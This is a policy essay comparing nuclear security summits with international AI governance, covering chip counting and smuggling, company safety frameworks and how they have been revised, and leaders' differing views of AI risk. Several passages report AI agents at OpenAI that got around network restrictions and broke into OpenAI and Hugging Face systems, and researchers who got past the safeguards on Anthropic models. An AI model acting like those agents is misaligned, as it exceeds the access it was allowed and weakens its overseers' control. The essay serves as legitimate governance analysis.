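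Model weights can be copied, which undermines the kind of pledge that worked at the nuclear summits. When Japan shipped the plutonium and highly enriched uranium from its 2014 pledge to the United States, it no longer had that material, although the International Panel on Fissile Materials reports that it still owns about 44 tonnes of other separated plutonium. If a country sent a model's weights abroad, it could keep a copy. It could promise to delete that copy, but nobody could confirm that it had not kept another.

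A developer that has released an open-weight model can take the file off its website, but it cannot retrieve the copies people have already downloaded or find out how many there are. A government might persuade a company not to release its next model this way, but it cannot recall the models already released.

Leaders would most like to measure what a model can do, such as help someone break into a computer network. Baker gives the example of a rule that would halt training once a model's hacking ability reached a certain level on an objective test. Developers and government institutes can run such tests, but the results depend on the tasks they choose, the software tools they give the model and how hard they try to draw out its abilities. A low score may only mean that the testers missed something. Two governments that weigh the same container of uranium will get nearly the same answer,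 and they already agree on roughly how much is dangerous. They have no comparable unit for hacking ability. Sastry and colleagues hoped in 2024 that better measures of capability would eventually allow more precise rules than compute thresholds.

### The case for counting chips

The best answer is that governments can count the hardware that frontier models depend on instead of the model files. Sastry and colleagues argue that chips, unlike data or models, can be "identified, counted, and tracked". Very few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost all advanced processors, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need.

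In one respect, a large number of chips is easier to find than a bomb's worth of uranium. The uranium takes up little space and needs no electricity, whereas 10,000 H100s need a building with industrial cooling and a 10-megawatt power supply.

Baker compared the likely difficulties of inspecting AI chips with those that states had overcome in nuclear arms control. Companies and governments might not want to reveal where their data centres are, for example, but nearly all states disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Baker roughly estimates that AI inspections would cost about as much as nuclear ones, or less. He concludes that the main problems could become as manageable as the nuclear ones if engineers first develop ways to check chips without exposing companies' secrets.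 His argument covers only training that uses very large numbers of specialised chips.

Later work adds some practical detail. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) suggests that inspectors read the unique identifier on each chip and compare a site's electricity use with what the declared chips should draw. Unexplained consumption could point to undeclared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker and colleagues, 2025) borrows the IAEA practice of checking a building's design, here to look for hidden rooms that could hold more chips.

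### Smuggled chips and chips already sold

Experience with export controls is less encouraging. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that about 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's total. The 90% confidence range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

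Epoch AI estimated this figure in two ways. It started with indictments and press investigations, which described nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents that had allegedly gone missing or left legal channels. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected smuggling, it reached a median of about 530,000. It also used reports on the number of sellers in China and the size of their deals, which gave about 700,000. The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is detected, and Epoch AI allowed for anything between 10% and 80%.

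Some of the evidence on AI chips resembles the evidence nuclear inspectors use. Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia found equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at its sites. The gap of about 50,000 is similar to what nuclear inspectors call "material unaccounted for", and doesn't by itself prove smuggling. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The IAEA looks for the same kind of mismatch between senders' and receivers' records of nuclear material.

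These figures show that governments did not have a reliable count of chips, but not that such a count is impossible, because no international register tracked each chip from the factory to the data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think such tracking is technically feasible for new chips, since so few factories make them. In the worst case, governments could stop production. Their assessment does not cover legal and commercial obstacles, or how the United States and China would check on each other.

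Koopmanschap and Barten are more worried about chips already sold. Of the 20.2 million frontier AI chips in Epoch AI's data, 15.7 million could be traced to the company that owned them. They expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is 5% of the total, enough to fill a hundred data centres with 10,000 chips each. If the owner were hiding chips, they say, nobody could rule out a secret facility with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

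Better training methods make the search for hidden chips harder. If the compute needed for a dangerous model fell by two-thirds each year, a project that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years. It would then fit in a data centre that satellites probably could not distinguish from other buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden chips to fail before the other parts of an inspection system do. A register of new chips would help somewhat. Epoch AI finds that the computing power sold each quarter has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, so untracked older chips would soon be a small share of the total, though they might still be enough to train a dangerous model.

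### A count that doesn't go down

Leaders could not use even a perfect register of chips the way they used the nuclear accounts. HEU at a research reactor was dangerous in itself, and other fuels could serve most of its purposes, so anyone could see that removing it was an achievement. An AI chip has many harmless uses, and removing it does not affect the models it has already helped to train.

Governments also want more chips. Sastry and colleagues report that the United States and the European Union have each put about $50 billion into chip manufacturing, and that many countries are building national computing centres. A leader could bring a complete list of the country's large data centres to an AI summit and invite inspectors to check it against serial numbers and electricity bills. The list would probably be longer at the next summit, and the leader would present the growth as good news.

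## Whether governments hold it and can make promises about it

Private companies would own most of the data centres on such a list. But "state-held" can mean that a government owns something, that the law lets it give orders to the owner, or that it can get those orders carried out. The common contrast with nuclear security, that governments held the uranium and could promise to give it up whereas companies hold frontier AI, is therefore too simple.

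Suppose a private company runs a research reactor on highly enriched uranium (HEU). The government doesn't own the fuel, but the company needs a licence, and the regulator can refuse to renew it unless the reactor switches to low-enriched fuel. If a suitable fuel exists and another country will take the HEU, the leader can safely promise to remove it. Owning the material is a much weaker basis for promising that it is secure. The US government owns the Y-12 complex, its main storage site for HEU, yet Tobey recounts that an 82-year-old nun and two companions got through several of its security barriers.

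### Orders, licences and the 98%

Holgate puts the invited countries' share of the world's weapons-usable material at more than 98%. That figure counts military and civilian stocks by country, so it does not show how much the governments owned. But the leaders at the summit headed governments that could give orders about nearly all the material, and that authority was what mattered for a summit. On the stock figures Tobey gives for 2016, the remaining 2% could still have come to 37 tonnes, enough for more than a thousand bombs.

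Leaders of countries without a stockpile could still contribute by promising new laws or border controls. Holgate counts 22 countries that have such material today, fewer than half the number that attended the summits. If a country had material, its leader could approve a planned removal or reactor conversion and have the sherpa work with the ministries to carry it out.

Tobey points out that much nuclear material and many large facilities are in private hands. Governments control them mainly through licensing and inspection. The US government added rules on guarding and accounting for material in the 1970s, after terrorist attacks alarmed the Nixon administration. Since 2004, UN Security Council Resolution 1540 has required every state to secure the nuclear material on its territory with "appropriate, effective" measures, but it doesn't define them. By the Obama administration's count, more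 than 30 countries updated their nuclear security laws, regulations or institutions during the summit years.

Alongside the leaders' meetings, the companies also held nuclear industry summits with representatives from about 35 countries. In 2016 they promised to protect their material at least to IAEA standards and to improve their cybersecurity. If a company had broken this promise, its regulator could still have imposed the same standard as a condition of its licence.

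The chief executives of these companies accept personal responsibility for the security of fissile material. American officials borrowed this idea and wanted the 2016 communiqué to state that national leaders bear the same responsibility and cannot delegate it. Other governments would not agree to this, and the leaders declared only that they were "conscious of our responsibility".

### Who can give orders about a frontier model

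Almost all frontier developers are private companies. According to *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, most of the leading ones are American, and China is the second-largest AI power. Most leaders therefore have no frontier developer to give orders to. Dennis and colleagues suggest that it may be important for an AI summit's host to have such companies. Because this would rule out most countries, they propose pairing a leading AI state with another host.

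The European Union has few frontier developers but a large market, and its AI Act covers models sold there wherever the developer is based. A code of practice sets out how companies can comply. Companies that sign it must maintain a safety framework, reassess it at least once a year and send every update to the EU's AI Office within five business days (Zhu, *Silent Revision*, 2026). The Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine developers and have a model restricted or withdrawn from the European market. The Act gives the Commission no comparable power over a model that a company trains and uses only in California.

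In the United States, the binding duties come mainly from individual states. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish a safety framework. A company that changes its framework materially must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it doesn't need the state's approval. New York has passed a similar law, the RAISE Act.

The federal government controls chip exports but no longer requires companies to report their largest training runs. Anthropic (2026) wrote in February that discussions of safety had yet to gain "meaningful traction at the federal level". The White House has since issued an Accord on Super Intelligence. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the accord encourages AI companies to take steps such as admitting outside evaluators.

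China has regulated generative AI services since 2023. Companies must carry out a security assessment and register their algorithms with the government before offering the public a service that could influence opinion. Beijing therefore has legal authority over its developers when they release a service, but it has not used this to make them publish plans for catastrophic risks. Three Chinese companies have promised at the AI summits to publish such plans, but *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) found that none had.

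Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that different groups have the abilities to build, check and stop frontier AI. Companies build the models and decide what to do with them, independent evaluators can inspect and warn, and governments can regulate only within their own borders. They conclude that at most companies an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". This understates the Commission's power over sales in Europe, but it is closer to the truth for the decision to train a model, which comes much earlier.

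### The promises made at Seoul

Government leaders could promise so little themselves that company pledges became one of the AI summits' main results. At the leaders' session in Seoul in May 2024, industry representatives described the safety measures they had taken, according to CSIS's *The AI Seoul Summit*. At the nuclear summits, by contrast, presidents and prime ministers reported on their own countries' progress.

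Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, whose text appears in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit the following February. The framework had to define the level of severe risk the company would find intolerable and explain how the company would stay below it. If no safeguard could keep the risk low enough, the company would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Governments could advise on the thresholds and receive confidential information, "as appropriate".

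Four more companies joined later. METR, a nonprofit that studies the risks of frontier models, tracks which companies have complied. The table shows compliance as of December 2025, based on METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

| | Published a framework | Published something more limited | Published no framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed at Seoul | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI, xAI | IBM, Samsung | Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu AI |
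| Joined later | Magic, Nvidia | | 01.AI, MiniMax |

That is 12 out of 20, or 60%, and Zhu still counted only twelve companies with frameworks in September 2026. The rate doesn't look far below that of the nuclear summits, where governments had carried out over three-quarters of their pledges by 2016, but each government had chosen its own pledges, while the AI companies had all promised the same document by the same date. The eight companies that failed to publish a full framework faced no penalty under the commitments. One of them, the Technology Innovation Institute, belongs to the government of Abu Dhabi, so state ownership did not help here either. Several large Chinese developers, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, were not on METR's list at all.

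Publishing a framework is also much easier than giving up uranium. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored the twelve documents on 65 criteria, many drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores were low, and many commitments were so vague that it was hard to predict what a company would do or to tell afterwards whether it had kept its word.

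### When a company changes its mind

Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. Zhu compared successive versions of seven companies' frameworks and found 306 significant changes to existing commitments. In 75% of these changes, the companies weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it elsewhere. They also added 173 new commitments.

Where companies published explanations of their revisions, they failed to clearly identify 64% of the significant changes. OpenAI, for instance, had committed to continue enabling government access to its models. The next version contained only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and none of the twelve items in OpenAI's list of changes mentioned this. xAI published no explanation for any of the four revisions Zhu examined, although the Seoul signatories had promised to give public reasons when their approach changed. The percentages are approximate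 because Zhu relied on language models for much of the classification and no second person checked it independently.

The best-known revision is Anthropic's. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, implied that the company would pause development or release if it could not keep catastrophic risks at an acceptable level. Anthropic dropped that commitment on 24 February 2026. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that some of the stronger safeguards, such as protecting model weights from theft by the most capable states, became recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic kept the protections it already had and promised to publish a risk report every three to six months and a list of nonbinding safety goals.

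Anthropic gave several reasons. Its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, the political climate had turned against regulation, and the strongest safeguards were very hard for one company to put in place alone. It also argued that a company that paused by itself would fall behind less careful rivals.

The old pledge was weaker than many people had thought. A footnote let Anthropic relax its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company had always been able to revise the policy. Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the change but came to think honesty about the constraints was better than a promise Anthropic would not keep. They still object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling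 Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between April and July.

The Seoul commitments allow a company's approach to "evolve" as long as it publishes its reasons, and this clause covers even the pledge not to develop or deploy a model that is too dangerous. Anthropic published its reasons for giving up its own commitment to pause, so it arguably stayed within the terms agreed at Seoul.

No government had to agree. When Anthropic loosened an earlier version in May 2025, no outside body could object, demand a justification or impose consequences, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026). By February 2026, California law required a company to justify changes to its legally required framework, which Anthropic keeps as a separate document, but the state still could not refuse them. By contrast, if a Ukrainian research institute had decided in 2011 to keep its HEU, the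 president who had promised to give it up could have overruled the institute.

### Companies ask for a slower pace

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the industry must slow the improvement of frontier models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators permanent access like that of employees, and that Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same. Both companies published further proposals on 30 November.

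Amodei announced that Anthropic had already delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights (quoted in full in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). This is more definite than anything in most of the frameworks, because it concerns a particular model and has a date. But Anthropic made the decision alone and could have reversed it alone, so no leader could have offered it at a summit.

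His essay also sets out five principles for legislation. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit evaluators into their companies. The law would limit how fast AI systems could take over the work of improving AI, and would govern the pace of frontier development more generally.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and his colleague Greg Brockman say they want limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they propose AI companies agree on these limits and put safeguards in place before each increase in capability. Companies could adopt such an agreement without any government, and could presumably leave it the same way. Amodei's principles would give a president something to sign and enforce. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We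 Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026) expects that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown and an agreement between countries, and would probably consider even a president's enforcement of those principles too little.

### The case for a smaller meeting

Frontier AI has one advantage over nuclear material in that far fewer organisations hold it. Belfield (2024) argues in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that international rules could focus on the 5 to 10 biggest companies, because almost nobody else can afford to train a frontier model. Many steps in making AI chips also depend on only one to three companies, whereas each type of equipment that the main nuclear export-control group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide.

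On these numbers, the governments of the United States and China could together cover nearly all frontier developers, while the organisers of the nuclear summits needed about fifty countries. Regulators could also inspect ten companies much more easily than hundreds of nuclear buildings. If both governments had the necessary legal powers, AI might meet this condition better than nuclear material did.

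Having only a few companies at the frontier does not create those powers, however. Even if there were only ten, each would still be free to revise its promises, and the Seoul commitments already included most of the leading American developers. The group at the frontier can also change quickly. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A developer outside the agreement might therefore match today's frontier within a year, and if it released the weights, many others would have them too. Hardly any country could build an enrichment plant and produce HEU that fast.

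Belfield assumes that frontier training will keep needing enormous amounts of compute. He accepts that his proposals would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, changed this. A meeting of two governments would also lose much of what made the nuclear summits work. The two would bargain over what each had to give up, as in arms control, and there would be no large group of other leaders bringing pledges of their own.

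### Authority that governments could acquire

Governments could choose to take most of the authority they lack. The US government wrote its first security rule for private holders of uranium only after some of the uranium had disappeared. Rosenbacke and colleagues give banking as another example, where supervision began as an agreement among the banks and legislation later made it binding. They reviewed fifty older safeguards of this kind and found that almost all began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. Their list probably leaves out voluntary schemes that never led to anything, so it can't show how often such schemes succeed.

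Belfield describes how such authority could grow for AI. Companies would first have to notify the government before a large training run, later submit a risk assessment, and eventually obtain approval, which rocket launches and some dangerous biological experiments already require. A government could also refuse large numbers of advanced chips to any company that did not comply. A US president with a law like this could tell a summit that no American company would train a model above a certain size without a licence. Other leaders might bring laws of their own, as many governments reported new nuclear security laws in the summit years.

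Passing such a law is much harder than approving a reactor conversion that officials have already planned. A legislature can refuse, and a new president can cancel an executive order, as happened with the American reporting rule. The first disclosure laws have had no visible effect on how openly companies revise their frameworks. Zhu found that companies left 60% of significant changes unclear before California's law took effect and 67% afterwards, but the sample of eight revisions is too small to judge the law by.

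Legal authority also doesn't guarantee that the company can do what the government orders. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and tests got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but didn't understand its significance until an audit in July, as Rosenbacke and colleagues recount.

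Protecting model weights from the most capable foreign intelligence services raises the same difficulty. Anthropic cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which judged that level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. If a legislature required it now, no company could comply on its own.

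## Whether leaders agree on the harm

Governments are unlikely to take on new powers over AI companies, or to use them against a company's wishes, unless their leaders think there is a serious harm to prevent. The leaders at the nuclear summits thought there was one, though they agreed on less than their communiqués suggested. Leaders can agree or disagree about how bad a harm would be, how likely it is, how it would come about, and who would suffer. For example, two presidents might both think a terrorist nuclear bomb would be a catastrophe, while only one expects terrorists ever to build one.

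### What leaders agreed about a terrorist bomb

Leaders had little reason to disagree about severity, because everyone knew what one bomb had done to Hiroshima in August 1945. That bomb was a fairly simple design using highly enriched uranium (HEU), so it was a reasonable guide to what a terrorist group might try to build. Tobey expects an attack to kill or badly injure tens or perhaps hundreds of thousands of people, cost many times as much as the attacks of September 2001, and very likely lead to war. Holgate writes that the blast and radiation from a single weapon could kill hundreds of millions, but this is probably a slip, since no city has that many people. Leaders could agree on the severity without an exact figure, because even the lowest of these estimates would make it the deadliest terrorist attack in history.

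They also had a clear account of how the harm would happen. Terrorists would steal or buy the material, make a crude bomb and take it to a city by truck or small boat. There was evidence for some of these steps. Al-Qaida had said it wanted a bomb, and in August 2001 Osama bin Laden reportedly discussed with a Pakistani nuclear scientist how to get one. Besides the 18 documented thefts and losses, Tobey mentions a 2007 armed attack on a South African site that held hundreds of kilograms of HEU.

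Likelihood was much harder to settle, and specialists had changed their minds about it before. Brian Jenkins, a terrorism expert at RAND, once called the detonation of a nuclear bomb "the least likely terrorist threat". A 1986 American intelligence estimate concluded that sophisticated terrorists could probably set off a device if they had enough material, but its analysts thought such groups would hold back because mass killing would alienate their own sympathisers. According to Tobey, this reasoning lost its force in the late 1990s, when al-Qaida and the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo raised the prospect of nuclear use. The attacks of September 2001 and the school massacre at Beslan in Russia then removed any doubt that some groups wanted to kill as many people as possible. Because none of these attacks was nuclear, they gave governments evidence about motive but little evidence about whether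 a group could build a bomb.

Estimates therefore still differed enormously. In a 2004 book, the Harvard political scientist Graham Allison judged a nuclear terrorist attack on America within ten years more likely than not. John Mueller, another political scientist, argued in *Atomic Obsession* (2010) that terrorists would have to clear about twenty hurdles, from finding the material to setting off the bomb. If they had an even chance at each one, their overall chance would be 0.5²⁰, or about one in a million. Ten years passed without an attack, but that doesn't show who was right, because even a 55% chance of an attack leaves a 45% chance of none, and governments spent those years improving security.

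Holgate also describes a North–South divide in how countries perceive the nuclear threat. She says many nonaligned states, mostly developing countries outside the major alliances, see nuclear security as a favour they do for the West, and some believe disarmament would end the danger of nuclear terrorism. She thinks the divide may have narrowed slightly during the summits but has widened again since.

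The organisers answered that an attack would hurt everyone. Tobey expects that it would stunt international trade, harming billions of people, and Holgate argues that the regions least able to cope would suffer most, wherever the bomb went off. A finance minister in a country with no nuclear material and no obvious enemies could follow that argument. The divide Holgate describes suggests that it persuaded some governments only while their leaders were attending summits.

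### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments came closest to a shared view of AI's dangers at the first AI summit. In the Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union recognised a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" from the most capable models. They were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and disinformation, and about the difficulty of keeping models aligned with human intentions. They agreed on how severe the harm could be and partly on how it would come about. They did not specify how likely it was, and a government could accept the word "potential" whether it thought the chance was one in three or one in a million.

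At the Paris summit in February 2025, China and India signed the final statement, but the United States and the United Kingdom refused. The British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't sufficiently address harder questions of national security. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the meeting that he had come to talk about AI's opportunities rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry. Britain seems to have wanted more about danger in the statement, whereas the Americans wanted to discuss it less, so their refusals are poor evidence that they agreed on the harm.

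The United States rejoined the signatories for the New Delhi declaration of February 2026, but a government could endorse all seven of the declaration's themes without deciding whether frontier models might cause a catastrophe. So although more governments signed than at Bletchley, they may agree less about the harm.

### The leaders' call of September 2026

A more specific statement came from outside the summit series. In September 2026 several people at the leading AI companies warned publicly that development was moving too fast, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, was soon discussing the warnings with foreign colleagues. He told the Norwegian news agency NTB that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had said they were losing control of what they made (*KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet*, 2026).

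Støre and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), on 21 September. It refers to AI systems that had recently got around testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real-world systems. The signatories ask companies for mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also want governments to share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore an international institution that could set standards and call states together when AI reaches certain capability levels.

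Counts of the signatories differ slightly. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) gives 22 leaders from 20 countries at the launch. The list of names matches both figures, because Finland's president and prime minister both signed and Ursula von der Leyen signed for the European Commission. Three of the 22 were the foreign ministers of Bahrain, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, gives 21 countries and the Commission.

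Stanciuc also lists the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India as major AI powers that had not signed, so the signatories governed hardly any of the companies whose models worried them. By contrast, the countries at the first nuclear summit held nearly all the material.

Some governments stayed off the list without rejecting the concern. That same week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency. Seven weeks later, France produced its own text, whose signatories cite the September call as part of the groundwork. The version in the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

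This "Paris Call" is more precise than most earlier statements about how the harm would come about. Its signatories, which include both companies and governments, single out misuse in cyberattacks and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and the risks from more autonomous or misaligned models, "including loss of control". *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA complained that the document lacked teeth. That is a fair objection to its value as a promise, but the document is still useful evidence of what the signatories believe, or are at least willing to say in public.

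### Hoaxes and export controls

Donald Trump, whose country has most of the leading AI developers, disagreed openly. A week before the leaders' call, he called the risks of AI a "hoax", described efforts to limit the technology as part of a conspiracy, and said he was himself a sufficient guardrail, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'* (2026). He also said the United States must not lose the AI race to China, as Geo News reported in *Trump rejects AI guardrails, calls fears of humanity's imminent extinction 'hoax'* (2026).

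Trump mainly disputed how likely the harm was. Duster (2026) reports in *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* that he complained of "negative forces" predicting things he said would not happen. A president who thinks extinction won't happen could in principle change his mind if the evidence changed, whereas no summit could sway one who expected extinction to be bearable.

Trump's administration had already treated a different AI harm as real. In June 2026 he signed an order setting up a voluntary 30-day government review of certain frontier models before release. The same month, after Amazon researchers reportedly found a way around the safeguards on two new Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the Commerce Department put export controls on both and ordered the company to cut off every foreign national, including its own non-American staff. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality,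 so it disabled both models worldwide until the department lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to the newsletter of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. The White House's later accord encouraging companies to admit outside evaluators also suggests that the administration sees risks worth evaluating.

The US government seems to accept that foreigners or criminals could misuse a frontier model, but to reject the idea that people could lose control of one. Leaders who discussed only whether AI is dangerous would miss this distinction. Agreement with the United States looks much more achievable on misuse than on loss of control.

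### One route to a bomb, many routes to an AI disaster

Almost everyone who feared nuclear terrorism feared the same sequence of events, which always began with somebody obtaining the material. People who fear AI have several in mind. Digital Watch's *From principles to practice*, an account of a discussion on governing advanced AI, divides them into four types: misuse by criminals or terrorists, accidents such as a wrong medical diagnosis, loss of control over systems that deceive people or evade oversight, and damage to society as a whole, particularly to jobs.

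Campaigners often put all of these harms into one appeal. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, threats to national security, mass unemployment and violations of human rights. A long list attracts more supporters, since each can sign for a different reason. But leaders who sign for different reasons may not support the same measures. One who signs because of unemployment, for example, has no particular reason to restrict access to a model that could help make a virus.

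UN Secretary-General António Guterres has emphasised different dangers on different occasions. In September 2026 he named "runaway artificial intelligence" as one of three existential threats to the world, along with the climate crisis and deepening inequality, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for global effort to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Two months later he told the Security Council about algorithms that choose military targets, the possible use of AI in nuclear command systems, and falsehoods that make peace harder to negotiate, as Xinhua reported in *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). These dangers would require action from different ministries, and governments disagree about some of them far more than others. The Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA) described loss of control as the most ominous risk under discussion and, in the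 same sentence, as "a contested vision".

### The evidence on likelihood

The International AI Safety Report gives leaders a common source of evidence. More than 100 experts wrote it under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The second edition, published in February 2026, groups the risks into malicious use, malfunctions (including loss of control) and effects on society. The evidence is strongest on misuse. Several developers had added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help a novice make a biological weapon. The experts' views on the likelihood of loss of control still varied widely. The report describes an "evidence dilemma" for governments, which may choose measures that don't work if they act early and may be too late if they wait for proof.

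Incidents since then, such as the break-ins by OpenAI's agents, have made some early steps towards loss of control less hypothetical. These incidents are comparable to the 18 thefts and losses of nuclear material, none of which led to a bomb. Those cases proved that guarded material could still go missing, and physicists could explain what a thief would still have to do to make a bomb with it. Nobody can similarly explain the remaining steps between an AI agent that breaks into a server and one that people cannot stop. One leader can therefore see an incident as a near miss while another sees it as an ordinary software fault.

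AI specialists disagree almost as much as Allison and Mueller did. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in late 2023. The median respondent put the chance that advanced AI would lead to human extinction, or to a similarly permanent loss of human power, at 5%. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. These answers are rough guesses, and the survey predates most of the systems that now worry governments. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10% but considered current models low-risk, according to that month's Center for AI Safety newsletter.

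The public may be more worried than the specialists. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 51% of American adults felt more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the AI experts it surveyed. Pew asked about AI in daily life, so the answers cover far more than catastrophe. Former presidents and prime ministers joined Nobel laureates and AI figures in The Elders' *Governments must act now to manage AI for the public good* (2026), citing public concern as well as scientific evidence. Public worry gives politicians a reason to act on AI but less help in choosing what to do, since a voter may be thinking of chatbots that talk to children or of job losses.

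Guterres hopes that a new UN scientific panel will give all countries the same evidence. That would help governments without their own experts, but it is unlikely to make leaders agree on the harm, because researchers who have read the same studies already disagree.

### Who would suffer

The poorer countries' position on AI differs from the one Holgate describes on nuclear security, in that few of them appear to regard AI safety as a favour to the West. Kenya and South Africa signed the September call. In November 2026 Barbados hosted a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown, where participants urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

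Leaders also fear being left without the technology. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said that every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms, and participants proposed shared regional pools of chips. The September signatories addressed the same concern when they promised to strengthen oversight without widening the gap in access. No country worried as much about losing highly enriched uranium, because research reactors could usually run on other fuel.

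The American export controls in June brought these two fears into conflict. Officials in Washington saw danger in foreigners having access to the models, while the immediate harm to users elsewhere was losing that access. The French and American governments agreed that frontier models could be dangerous but disagreed about whom to protect. France's president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that American officials recognised the danger, but criticised the order as "strictly nationalist", according to Capacity's *AI bosses caution G7 frontier models are too dangerous to ignore*.

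### Whether AI needs its own Hiroshima

Nuclear history gives limited support to the idea that leaders will act on AI only after an undeniable disaster. Hiroshima settled how bad a nuclear explosion would be, but almost 65 years passed before leaders held a summit on keeping nuclear materials from terrorists. Soon after the bombing, the Soviet Union hurried to build its own bomb and rejected the American plan for international control. After an AI disaster, some governments might likewise conclude that they needed more powerful AI.

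The leaders who went to Washington in 2010 wanted to prevent an act of nuclear terrorism, which had never happened. They were responding to thefts of nuclear material, al-Qaida's statements, and attacks with ordinary weapons and hijacked aircraft. Governments have also begun to act on partial evidence about AI. The Commerce Department restricted two models because of a reported weakness in them, and Støre and Stubb gathered their signatures within weeks of the warnings from inside the companies.

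These steps were modest, however. The controls lasted less than a month, and the September call is not binding. Leaders might accept very expensive measures only after many people have died, and even then they might learn about the wrong danger. If criminals used a model to shut down hospitals, governments would learn a great deal about cyberattacks but very little about loss of control, and investigators might argue for months over how much the AI had contributed. If people permanently lost control of a powerful system, nobody would be able to apply the lesson.

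At Bridgetown, Guterres proposed that countries be more open about serious incidents and near misses, which is a better way to get such evidence. Nuclear officials used the 18 thefts and losses in a similar way. His proposal depends on companies and governments reporting events that embarrass them.

### Whether severity is enough

The nuclear summits seem to show that leaders can act together without agreeing on likelihood, provided they agree that the harm would be terrible. Whether the same holds for AI depends largely on what the leaders have to give up. Suppose a harm would cost L and has a probability p, and a measure costing C would remove a fraction r of the risk. A leader who simply weighs costs against benefits will support the measure if p × r × L is greater than C. The lowest probability at which it is worthwhile is therefore

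p* = C ÷ (r × L)

C was usually small for nuclear materials. Tobey describes the costs of security as tiny compared with the consequences of an attack, and small even compared with most budgets for nuclear operations. The threshold was so low that two leaders whose estimates differed tenfold could both reasonably agree to send away some old reactor fuel.

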